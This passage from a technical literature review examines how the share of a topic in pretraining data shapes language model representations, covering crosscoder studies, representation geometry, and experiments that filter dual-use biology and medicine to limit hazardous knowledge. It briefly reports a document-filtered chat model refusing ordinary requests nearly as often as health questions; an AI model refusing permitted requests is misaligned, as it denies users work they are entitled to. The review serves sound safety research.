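The estimates were checked by switching off the ten most important features on each task. In Pythia-1B, the results had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. But the relative indirect effect does not show whether the total effect is large, and because it uses absolute values, it does not show whether a feature helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another.

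Crosscoders match features by the text that activates them, so they can also compare runs with different seeds or different shares of a topic. However, having the same features, like having equal probe accuracy, does not mean that two models arrange those features the same way.

### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters, using crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer. They looked for checkpoints where performance on subject–verb agreement or the activations themselves had changed sharply. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from about chance at 128 million training tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. It then stayed stable until the end of the run at 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. The table gives the relative indirect effect of some of these features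 at three checkpoints.

| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

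Detectors for whole grammatical categories mostly replaced detectors for particular fragments and words. The 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints shared many of their most important features, as one would expect from their similar accuracy, but many others mattered at only one of the two. OLMo-1B showed the same trend over a longer period. Its accuracy mostly leveled off at 33 billion tokens, while its activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

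Some of the change after accuracy levels off may still be ordinary improvement. Accuracy here depends only on which of two words is more probable, so it does not rise when the model becomes more confident in an answer it already gets right. The labels also involve judgment, although the annotators did not see the relative indirect effects while writing them. In addition, the crosscoder describes the finished model less well than the early ones. Replacing Pythia's real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised its loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of this difference arises because the early model's loss was already high, but the crosscoder probably also misses some late features.

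The BLOOM results are more relevant to corpus share, because BLOOM trained on many languages. Early in the run, it had separate features for the same construction in different languages, and many of these later merged. Among its ten most frequent languages, Portuguese accounts for about 6% of the text and Arabic for 5%. By the end of the run, Portuguese shared many of its most important features with other languages in Latin script, while Arabic shared few. Corpus share is unlikely to explain this difference, because the two percentages are so close. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that differences in script and grammar explain it.

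### The turning point around step 1,000

Three or four checkpoints are too few to show when features form. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, that is roughly 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run.

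Ge and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder vector at different checkpoints. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. The directions then changed slowly, and at the end of training they still noticeably resembled those from just after step 1,000. Most features that formed were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present at nearly all the later checkpoints to exceed 60%.

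Some of this turning may be a rotation of the whole representation. Procrustes alignment between the checkpoints could rule this out. Pythia's learning rate was still rising at step 1,000, so the training schedule may partly explain when the turning point occurs.

There is more direct evidence that features moved relative to one another. Using a formula from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, Ge and colleagues calculated how much of the activation space each feature had to itself:

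Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one. A feature that overlaps with no other has D = 1, and two equally strong features pointing in opposite directions have D = ½ each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the initial features being compressed to make room for new ones. If new features can displace old ones within a run, topics might plausibly displace each other when their shares change, though that would need its own experiment.

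Loss falls quickly before step 1,000, even though few features are forming. The model is mostly learning how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Both frequencies depend directly on the mixture, so changing biology's share will change the model's predictions at this stage.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with when each feature was strongest. The order was clearer for specific types of feature. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

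Dating changes by a model's answers is least reliable in this early period. A language model's final stage, the readout, gives each vocabulary token a score h · w, where h is the last activation vector and w is that token's row in a learned matrix. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000, and the model preferred "is" to "are". When they applied the finished model's readout to the same h, "are" scored higher. The activations already encoded the plural, but the early readout did not yet translate that into the correct verb. Pythia's readout reorganizes between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, a period that includes the turning point.

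He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Raising it closed the gap between activations and answers sooner and had little effect on final loss, though they trained each model only once. The gap matters for the delay hypothesis because the readout learns a token from examples where that token is the correct next token. Each such example moves the token's row in the readout toward the current activation vector, and biology terms get fewer of these updates when biology's share is small. A low-share model could therefore be late to produce the right biology terms even if its activations developed as early as a high-share model's. Its accuracy would then overstate the delay in its representation.

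### Expansion and compression

Following single features leaves out the overall shape of a representation, such as how many directions it uses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. Let σᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal direction, and pᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ its fraction of the total. Their measure of effective rank, called RankMe, is

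RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have equal variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6. (The formula that Parra used for effective dimensions gives 1.9 in the same case, so values from the two measures are not comparable.)

The other measure describes how quickly variance declines from the largest direction to the smallest. It fits a power law,

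σᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The tenth direction has a tenth as much variance as the first when α = 1, and a hundredth as much when α = 2.

Loss fell fairly steadily throughout pretraining in OLMo 2 and Pythia, but these measures rose and fell in three phases:

- **Warmup.** While the learning rate was rising, the activations collapsed onto a few directions, and the model's output was repetitive.
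- **Entropy-seeking.** The effective rank grew two- to threefold. In Pythia, the model's predictions came to resemble those of a lookup model that finds the longest match for the preceding words in the corpus and predicts what followed it there. On the trivia questions used for this comparison, 89% of the matches were five tokens or shorter.
- **Compression-seeking.** Variance became concentrated in the leading directions again. The resemblance to the lookup model stopped increasing, while accuracy on the trivia questions rose sharply.

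Li and colleagues found these phases in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and at different depths. They describe the link between geometry and ability as mainly correlational. The largest OLMo 2 model they compared, with 7 billion parameters, may also have begun another round of expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

Results from a small linear model suggest how word frequencies could produce these phases. The model had more classes to predict than dimensions to represent them in, and some classes were more common than others. It separated the common classes first, then the rare ones, which it encoded largely in the directions that already dominated. The compression phase disappeared if all classes were equally common or if there were enough dimensions for every class. So the frequency distribution can alter how geometry develops,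 at least in a linear model. However, making all frequencies equal is a much cruder change than quadrupling one topic's share of the data.

Neither measure is well suited to detecting a change in one small topic. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions rose from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, roughly chance for questions with four options. Much of the information used to answer the questions is evidently in directions with less variance. Training could reorganize these directions for biology while barely changing the effective rank of general web text, so biology texts alone would make a better test set, as they would for CKA.

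The choice of text matters for other measures too. *J-space, open models* (Elie, July 2026) reports a test of "corpus dependence", which appears to vary the text over which a measurement is averaged, not the text used for pretraining. An AI model ran the experiments and wrote most of the article, so the article is better treated as a lead than as evidence.

### The order in which skills appear

If the phases of training are similar across models, skills might also appear in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as converting a word to uppercase or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that combine several steps. They tested models roughly every 20 billion tokens over the first trillion tokens of training. In the main analysis, they counted a task as having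 "emerged" once a model's accuracy on it exceeded 80%.

The models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge, and finally to do harder reasoning and multistep tasks. The order was similar across ten models from four families, with rank correlations that averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its parts, but in three cases it emerged before both.

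The four families differ in architecture, size, vocabulary and training schedule as well as data. This makes their agreement stronger evidence of a common order, but any disagreement is hard to attribute to the data mixture. The most useful comparison is between Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the same project. Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, and their correlation was 0.87.

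Model size seems to matter at least as much as training data. The four 7-billion-parameter models come from three families, and their six pairwise correlations average 0.89. Pairs of different sizes within the OLMo 2 or Pythia family average 0.82, even though the Pythia models all trained on the same text in the same order. These comparisons involve few models and lack a baseline from runs that differ only in random seed, but they give little reason to think that ordinary differences between mixtures reorder the curriculum.

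The agreement between models is probably somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learned in one group at the end, so two models can agree by failing at the same hard tasks. The correlations also dropped substantially when they defined emergence as reaching a certain fraction of a model's own best score. They explain that a weak model can reach most of its best score early without being good at the task.

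Most of this evidence concerns accuracy. To connect it to representations, Liu and colleagues computed a vector for each task by averaging a model's activations over prompts that it answered correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. The researchers could predict the curve of a combined task they had left out from these similarities alone, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. These predictions work within one model, since two models could learn the tasks in the same order and still arrange the task vectors differently.

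A common order of learning tasks is also compatible with both main hypotheses about share. If a larger share of biology only speeds up the learning of biology, biology tasks should move earlier in the order while the rest stays much the same. String manipulation and general knowledge tasks are a poor test of this because they don't belong to one small topic whose share differs between the models.

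### Literature early, science and code late

Different domains do seem to matter at different times within one run. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked at how far a training step moves the weights toward their final values. If θ_t are the weights before step t and θ* are the final weights, the contribution of the step is

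‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

They estimated how much each example contributed to this, using 100 examples from each of 26 domains at each stage of training. Because every domain had the same number of examples, none could rank highly just by being common in the sample. In the first half of training, text about science and computers was overrepresented among the lowest contributors. Later it ranked higher, while books and literature became more common among the low contributors. This shift appeared broadly across 18 versions of Pythia with different sizes, starting weights or data orders.

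The result is about weights, which can change without changing the representation. It also depends on which checkpoint is treated as the end of training. Replacing step 143,000 with step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking of examples, but much earlier endpoints changed it considerably. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured how much examples helped the model predict text from a particular domain, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science. This evidence is therefore not enough to conclude that models represent literature first and science later.

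Measurements of loss give a partly similar order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in a validation set while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ ℓᵢ,after + Δᵢ[1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, Δᵢ is the size of the drop, λᵢ is its steepness and τᵢ is its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. On average, tokens from books, academic papers and general web text had the earliest learning times. Mathematics and knowledge-heavy text came next, and reasoning, question answering and code came last. Based on Nishida and colleagues' results on science, one might have expected academic papers to come late.

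The domains differed mainly in when the drop occurred. When Wang and colleagues aligned the drops by their midpoints, the average shape was almost identical in every domain they compared. Tokens that are rare, or that need a long context to predict, also tended to be learned late. A domain may be learned late because it makes up a small share of the data, because it is inherently harder, or both. The order in which domains are learned in a single run isn't enough to tell which.

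Wang and colleagues could separate them better with synthetic data. They trained two small models on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths. Each length made up 10% of the first model's data, while its share of the second model's data was proportional to 1/L², where L is the length. The shortest expressions therefore made up about 65% of the second mixture and the longest 0.65%. For each test expression, they counted how many others each model had learned before it. The two models' counts had a correlation of 0.87, so a large change in shares left most of the learning order intact.

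That supports the delay hypothesis for loss, but the comparison is somewhat biased toward it. The comparison includes only the 5,955 of 10,000 test expressions with a visible learning time in both models. This excludes any expression that one model learned and the other never did, which would be evidence against a pure delay.

In another experiment, they resumed training from a saved checkpoint and moved ten percentage points of the data to expressions that the original model had been about to learn. The new runs reached their target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on the checkpoint. The drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper at their peak, so the higher share mostly made the model learn earlier. Extra examples helped most when they were near the limit of what the model could already do, and helped little when they were far too easy or too hard. Increasing biology's share might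 therefore affect elementary and advanced material differently.

### When a representation has settled

The different-endpoint hypothesis assumes that a run has an endpoint to compare. Whether one exists depends on the measure.

| What researchers track | What "settled" would mean | State at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It stops improving | Agreement in Pythia-1B is stable from 4 billion tokens |
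| Important features | The same features keep driving the answers | Many change between 4 and 286 billion tokens in Pythia-1B |
| Feature directions | Decoder vectors stop turning | Pythia's are still turning slowly |
| Overall geometry | Effective rank and α level off | OLMo 2 7B may be entering another cycle |
| Predictions | The probabilities given to text stop changing | Pythia's vary within a narrower range |
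| Weights | They stop moving | Their distance from the final weights is zero by definition |

Only accuracy clearly settles, and it is the least informative about representation. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback–Leibler Divergence* found that Pythia's predictions followed a more constrained path during training than its weights did. A model's behavior may therefore be close to settled while its weights are still changing. The subspaces in *Subspace Chronicles* were also still rotating near the end of training. The linear representations of individual facts could settle at other times.

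Slow change late in training is weak evidence that a representation is close to its endpoint. The learning rate is usually low by then, so each step changes the weights very little even if the model has much left to learn. To test this, a researcher could continue the run at a higher learning rate, take copies at different points, and decay the learning rate separately for each copy. If the representations in the finished copies were still closely similar after the run had doubled in length, the researcher could reasonably call the representation settled for practical purposes.

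Until then, the finished 1% and 4% biology models could differ only because both were still changing when training ended. It would be better to compare the finished 1% model with many checkpoints of the 4% run, each with its own learning-rate decay, and not only with the checkpoint that had seen the same amount of biology. If even the best match fell clearly short of the seed baseline, and the gap remained as the 1% run continued, it would be more likely that the two runs have different endpoints.

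## Removing biology and medicine from the corpus

Several groups have trained separate models on different amounts of biology or medicine, mostly to test whether they can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by removing the relevant text from its pretraining data. They had little reason to study representations for this purpose. Nearly all of these experiments measured loss or test scores, and the few internal measurements come from probes.

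### What a filter removes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from a corpus of educational web pages while trying to keep biology. They counted clinical information, human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or nonmedical genetics. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text.

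One of their filters drops whole documents. It flagged 18% of the pages, yet only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. It also let a good deal of medicine through, because most pages contain a little: only about 23% had no medical tokens at all. Their other filter labels individual tokens, with an error rate of about 11%, and they used it in two ways:

- **Loss masking.** The model still reads medical tokens as context, but training ignores its predictions of them.
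- **Removal.** A placeholder replaces each medical token, and training ignores the prediction there too.

A model's exposure to a topic therefore depends on both how often the topic's tokens appear in its input and how often it is trained to predict them. Most experiments change the two together. Loss masking removes most of the training to predict those tokens but keeps them in the input.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from English Wikipedia, where it made up 3.7% of the tokens, and trained models with 254 million parameters. Their weak filter dropped articles whose main topic was biology. Their strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the removed ones.

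*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained the largest models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens each. The filters targeted only "dual-use" biology topics, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 4.96%.

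These percentages overstate how much dual-use text the corpus contained. On a labeled test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents the list flagged contained dual-use text. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens.

### Loss expressed as a delay

Rathi and Radford summarize the effect on loss as a compute slowdown. They trained models of increasing size on the unfiltered corpus and plotted each one's loss on medical papers against the compute used to train it. For a filtered model trained with compute C_f, they then read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss. The slowdown is

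C_f / C_b

When trained with medical tokens removed, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicts medical papers no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction is about 1/30. Parameters and training tokens grow together in this series, so the unfiltered model that matches token removal would have about √7,000 ≈ 84 times fewer of each, or roughly 22 million parameters and 430 million tokens. The smallest models in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the exact 1/7,000 figure may depend on extrapolating beyond the data.

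This measure always expresses a topic's lost share of the data as a delay, because any loss on medical text matches some point on the unfiltered curve, whatever the filtered model's activations look like. The tiny unfiltered model would write poor English and know little biology, while the filtered model is much better at both. The two are very unlikely to represent a medical paper in the same way, even if they predict it equally well.

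The filtered model would need more than 7,000 times as much training to catch up, if it caught up at all, because its medical loss falls more slowly with compute than the unfiltered model's does. This seems to be evidence against the idea that filtering simply slows the learning of medicine by a constant factor. If it did, the slowdown would be about the same at every model size, but it grew with size under both kinds of filtering.

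However, loss is an especially harsh measure of the effects of token filtering. According to He and colleagues' account of the readout, this filtering removes the examples that teach a model to produce medical words, so medical loss could stay high at every model size even if the activations kept improving. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this bias, particularly for loss masking, and also tested their largest models on questions.

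Shilov and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting each vocabulary token's score after training, so that a model doesn't appear to lack knowledge merely because it gives all biology terms too low a probability. They convert the adjusted loss into a compute penalty, the percentage by which an unfiltered model's compute could be cut while still matching the filtered model. A 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown, because the unfiltered model needs only a twentieth of the compute.

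| Test articles | Penalty, weak filter | Penalty, strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% |

The weak filter did little harm to neighboring subjects, although a 7% penalty suggests that models learn some medicine and chemistry from biology articles. The strict filter harmed them much more, mainly because it removed those subjects' own articles. It also raised the slowdown on biology from 20 to 25, so the weakly filtered model had learned some biology from those articles, but not much by this measure.

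The negative penalties mean that filtered models did better on general topics, as expected, since they trained on more of that text. But removing biology makes room for only about 4% more of everything else, which seems too little to explain a 10% gain by itself. Learning biology may also take up capacity that the model would otherwise use for other topics. The evidence for this is weak, because loss changes so slowly with compute that a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the penalty.

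### Test scores

Results on test questions are broadly similar for medicine. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The models' written answers to health questions were often fluent but false. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, so it had evidently learned what kinds of things can be described as causes but little about botulism itself.

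O'Brien and colleagues used two tests of dual-use biology. The first is a multiple-choice test that excludes questions other models could answer from the options alone. The second presents each option separately as a continuation of the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Model | Multiple choice | Most probable continuation | General knowledge (MMLU) |
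|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filters brought scores on the second test down to about chance but left multiple-choice scores about ten points above it. The filtered models may have kept some relevant biology that they could use only when they saw the options. They may also have learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such tricks explain some of their other results. The differences between the two filters are too small to interpret, because each score on the 868 multiple-choice questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

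The effects of filtering may not last. Further training on the removed subject can restore much of the lost performance, as *DETER* (2026) found for medical text.

### Adding biology to a late checkpoint

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *TheBioCollection*, added biology instead of removing it. They assembled 52.6 billion tokens about small molecules, proteins, genomes, cells and biological pathways, much of it by turning database records into sentences. They then continued training two copies of a 16-billion-parameter model from a late checkpoint, one on general and scientific text and the other on the same text plus the new corpus. The model's earlier pretraining had included no biological corpus, although its general text presumably contained some biology.

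| Tasks | Original checkpoint | General and scientific text | Same text plus TheBioCollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 0.223 | 0.410 | 0.513 |
| Proteins | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.407 |
| Genomic sequences | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Cells and pathways | 0.335 | 0.625 | 0.609 |
| Overall | 0.223 | 0.385 | 0.499 |

More than half of the overall gain, 0.162 out of 0.276, came without the new corpus. But the general and scientific text already included about 54 billion tokens of biomedical papers, slightly more than the new corpus contains. The last two columns therefore show the effect of adding more biology, in a different form, to text that already contained a lot of it.

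The form of the added text seems to matter. The new corpus helped most with genomic sequences, where a typical task is to find a regulatory element in a stretch of DNA and give its coordinates. The corpus contains exercises in the same format, so the model could have learned the format as well as the biology. The corpus did not improve performance on tasks about cells, which it covers thinly. With the extra biology, the average over five general-language benchmarks fell only from 69.9 to 69.0.

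These results are all task scores, so they do not show whether the new text reorganized the model's existing representation of biology or added new skills on top of it. Because the experiment changes the mixture only near the end of pretraining, it also cannot show what a larger share of biology from the start would do.

### Inside the filtered models

Of these language-model experiments, only Rathi and Radford's includes internal measurements. They trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. The probes were only marginally less accurate on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then tested a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease preprints. Probes for this distinction did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones.

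The pattern resembles run C in the three-word example, which kept the biology words apart from "carburetor" but no longer distinguished them from each other. If so, a filtered model still has a region of activation space for medicine, but that region has less detail. A researcher who measured only how well the model separated medicine from everything else would conclude that filtering had barely changed the representation.

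This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that removing a domain's text changes how a model represents the domain. However, Rathi and Radford ran the finer test only on their smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. The gap might close in larger models, as it did for the broader distinction. In that case, removing the text would seem to delay the representation rather than change its final form.

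The good results on the broader distinction may not reflect medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model separates tokens it was trained on from tokens it was not. Probes on untrained models would help test how much learning the task requires.

A broad distinction between medical and other text can still be useful. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. So developers could still align a model's behavior on medical questions after filtering out medical text, at least when the goal was to refuse them all. Telling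 a safe medical question from an unsafe one might require the finer distinctions that token filtering seems to weaken.

The document-filtered model generalized poorly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. This is somewhat surprising, because probes could distinguish medical from nonmedical tokens in document-filtered models too. Evidently, a model does not always learn to act on a property that can be read from its activations.

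Filtered models probably get much of their remaining representation of medicine from adjacent text. A page on cell biology can teach a model about proteins, membranes and infection without mentioning a patient, and ordinary English teaches it what a cause or a treatment is. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about passages on the removed topics roughly as well as the unfiltered model. Some of those questions may require little more than matching words, but the models could clearly still process such text. The strictest form of the delay hypothesis holds that only exposure to the domain itself matters, which implies that adjacent text should not help.

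Protein models are a useful comparison because biologists can measure some of what these models should represent. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained networks to fill in missing parts of amino-acid sequences, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without. They then trained a probe to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The probe used attention weights, which determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others.

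Removing all viral proteins reduced the probe's precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points in models with 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points in models with 3 billion. Precision on other proteins rose by 0.6 points in the larger models. The drop on viral proteins is fairly small, probably because all proteins fold according to the same physics, so the model can learn much of what it needs from other proteins. But the drop grew with model size, whereas the gap on Rathi and Radford's broad medical probe shrank, so larger models may not always make up for missing text. The comparison is limited because these models are trained on protein sequences instead of prose, and the probe uses attention weights instead of activations.

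### Amounts compared so far

None of these studies compared representations across several shares of biology in the pretraining data, and no other published study seems to have done so. The table lists the amounts each study compared.

| Study | Amounts compared | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, main experiments | Unfiltered, document-filtered and token-filtered text | Loss, test scores and probe accuracy |
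| Rathi and Radford, varying the threshold | Filters that remove 3% to 50% of all tokens | Loss |
| Shilov and colleagues | Unfiltered text, the weak filter and the strict filter | Loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Unfiltered text and four combinations of filters | Test scores |
| Seo and colleagues | A checkpoint and two continuations of it | Task scores |
| Maiwald and colleagues | All proteins and four nested filters | Loss, predicted effects of mutations, and a contact probe for the two widest filters |

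The study in the second row comes closest to testing a series of shares, but its stricter thresholds also removed large amounts of nonmedical text, so the share of medicine was not the only thing that changed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses a realistic mixture in which virology and three other specialist domains together make up 1% of the data. It keeps those proportions fixed as the models grow, so it does not test the effect of share either.

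Results from removing nearly all of a topic may also be a poor guide to the effect of raising its share from 1% to 4%. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their token labels, which let some medical tokens back in and removed other tokens at random. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. If representations respond in the same way, adding a small amount of an absent topic could change them far more than later quadrupling its share.

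O'Brien and colleagues have released models that would allow a first comparison without new pretraining. These include the unfiltered model and the two filtered ones described above, plus one with a much milder filter, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final stage. Many of the models come with intermediate checkpoints. A researcher could give all the models the same passages, some on the removed topics and some on ordinary biology, and compute CKA and Procrustes distance between models at matching layers.

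The main obstacle is the lack of a seed baseline, since there appears to be only one run for each filter. This is less of a problem for two of the models, which had the same strong filter in the main stage and differ only in how their final 50 billion tokens were filtered. If they started the final stage from the same checkpoint, as seems likely, a researcher could compare them by subspace angles too. All these comparisons are between removing a topic and leaving it at its natural level. An experiment that added different amounts of toxic forum text and probed the resulting models comes closer to varying a topic's share.

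## Adding toxic forum text in steps up to 25%

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one language model on six different shares of toxic text and examined their internal representations. They suspected that filtering out toxic text makes a model harder to control later. A model trained on little toxic text might store toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated features, so that suppressing toxicity would damage other abilities. If so, a topic's share would affect the geometry of its representation, as the different-endpoint hypothesis predicts. They tested this by measuring geometry in a toy network and probe accuracy in larger models. Probe accuracy alone cannot show that the toy result carries over to larger models, because a feature can become easier to read without overlapping less with others.

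### Entanglement in four dimensions

Li and colleagues generated toy training data from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which runs through the same four symbols in its own fixed order, such as ABCD or ACBD. Each chain can start at any symbol, so the three chains produce 12 distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues treat each sequence as a feature. Their transformer had four layers and only four dimensions in which to represent all 12 features. They included less data from one chain than from the others, varied the size of this gap, and trained ten networks with different seeds on each dataset.

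They took the direction of a feature from the weights of a linear probe, scaled to length one. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means another feature lies along the same line. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions count as fully entangled. In the regular pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, each feature is 144° from two others, so its entanglement is |cos 144°| ≈ 0.81.

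Twelve directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions. The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among N directions in M dimensions:

√((N − M) / (M(N − 1))) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

The true minimum here is slightly higher than the Welch bound. Casazza, Campbell and Tran (2022), in *The core of a Grassmannian frame*, explain that directions reach that bound only if every pair overlaps equally, which is impossible for more than M(M + 1)/2 directions in M dimensions, or ten in four dimensions. With more directions than that, the largest overlap is at least 1/√M, which is 0.5 in four dimensions. Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, found an arrangement of 12 lines in four dimensions whose largest overlap is 0.5.

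One feature can have a lower entanglement at the expense of the rest. If one of the 12 had a dimension to itself, its entanglement would be 0, but the other 11 would have to share three dimensions. In the best arrangement of 11 lines in three dimensions that Conway and colleagues found, the closest lines are 44.4° apart, an overlap of 0.71.

In the trained networks, entanglement for the two well-sampled chains averaged about 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled than this when the chain had little data, and their entanglement fell toward 0.8 as its data increased. This agrees with the hypothesis, but 0.8 is high. Twelve random directions in four dimensions would average about 0.84, so even the well-sampled features were barely better separated than chance. Perhaps separating them fully would have helped the network little, since sequences from the same chain, or with the same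 last symbol, have something in common.

It is also unclear how many directions the experiment compared. Li and colleagues write that they probed for each combination of feature and last symbol, then averaged over the symbols. That could leave one direction per chain, and three directions fit into four dimensions with no overlap. In that case neither minimum would apply, and an entanglement of 0.8 would need another explanation. The experiment also measured only trained networks, so the rare chain's features might have caught up with more training.

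### Why frequent features overlap less

There is a simple reason to expect frequency to reduce overlap. Suppose features i and j overlap by an amount c, and the network reads each one along its own direction. When only j is active, with strength 1, the reading for i is c instead of 0, which is a squared error of c². The same happens the other way around. If the features are active with small probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the overlap costs on average about

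c²(pᵢ + pⱼ)

Overlap adds 0.02c² to the loss for two features that are each active 1% of the time, and 0.08c² for two that are each active 4% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise explains that a frequent feature interferes with others on more examples, so the same overlap adds more loss. If a network must have some overlap, its loss is therefore lowest when the overlap is among rare features.

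*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* provides better evidence for this than the Markov chains do. In one set of its experiments, a small network compresses 1,000 features that differ only in frequency, with the i-th feature's frequency often proportional to 1/i. Under training settings that encourage strong superposition, the most frequent features had the longest vectors, and their average squared overlap was close to the square of the Welch bound. Rarer features had shorter vectors and overlapped more. In a network with m dimensions, this frequent group contained roughly m²/2 features, or about 200 of the 1,000 in 20 dimensions. If the 400th feature became four times as frequent, it would match the 100th and should move into the frequent group.

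These networks trained on fresh data until saturation, so rare features probably aren't just learned later than common ones. That supports the different-endpoint hypothesis, at least for a very simple network.

The effect could be much weaker in a language model, which has far more dimensions. With half a million directions in 1,024 dimensions, the Welch lower bound on the largest overlap between any two is only about 0.03. Nobody knows how many features such a model stores, so it is hard to say whether toxicity or biology would have to overlap much with other features at any realistic share of the data.

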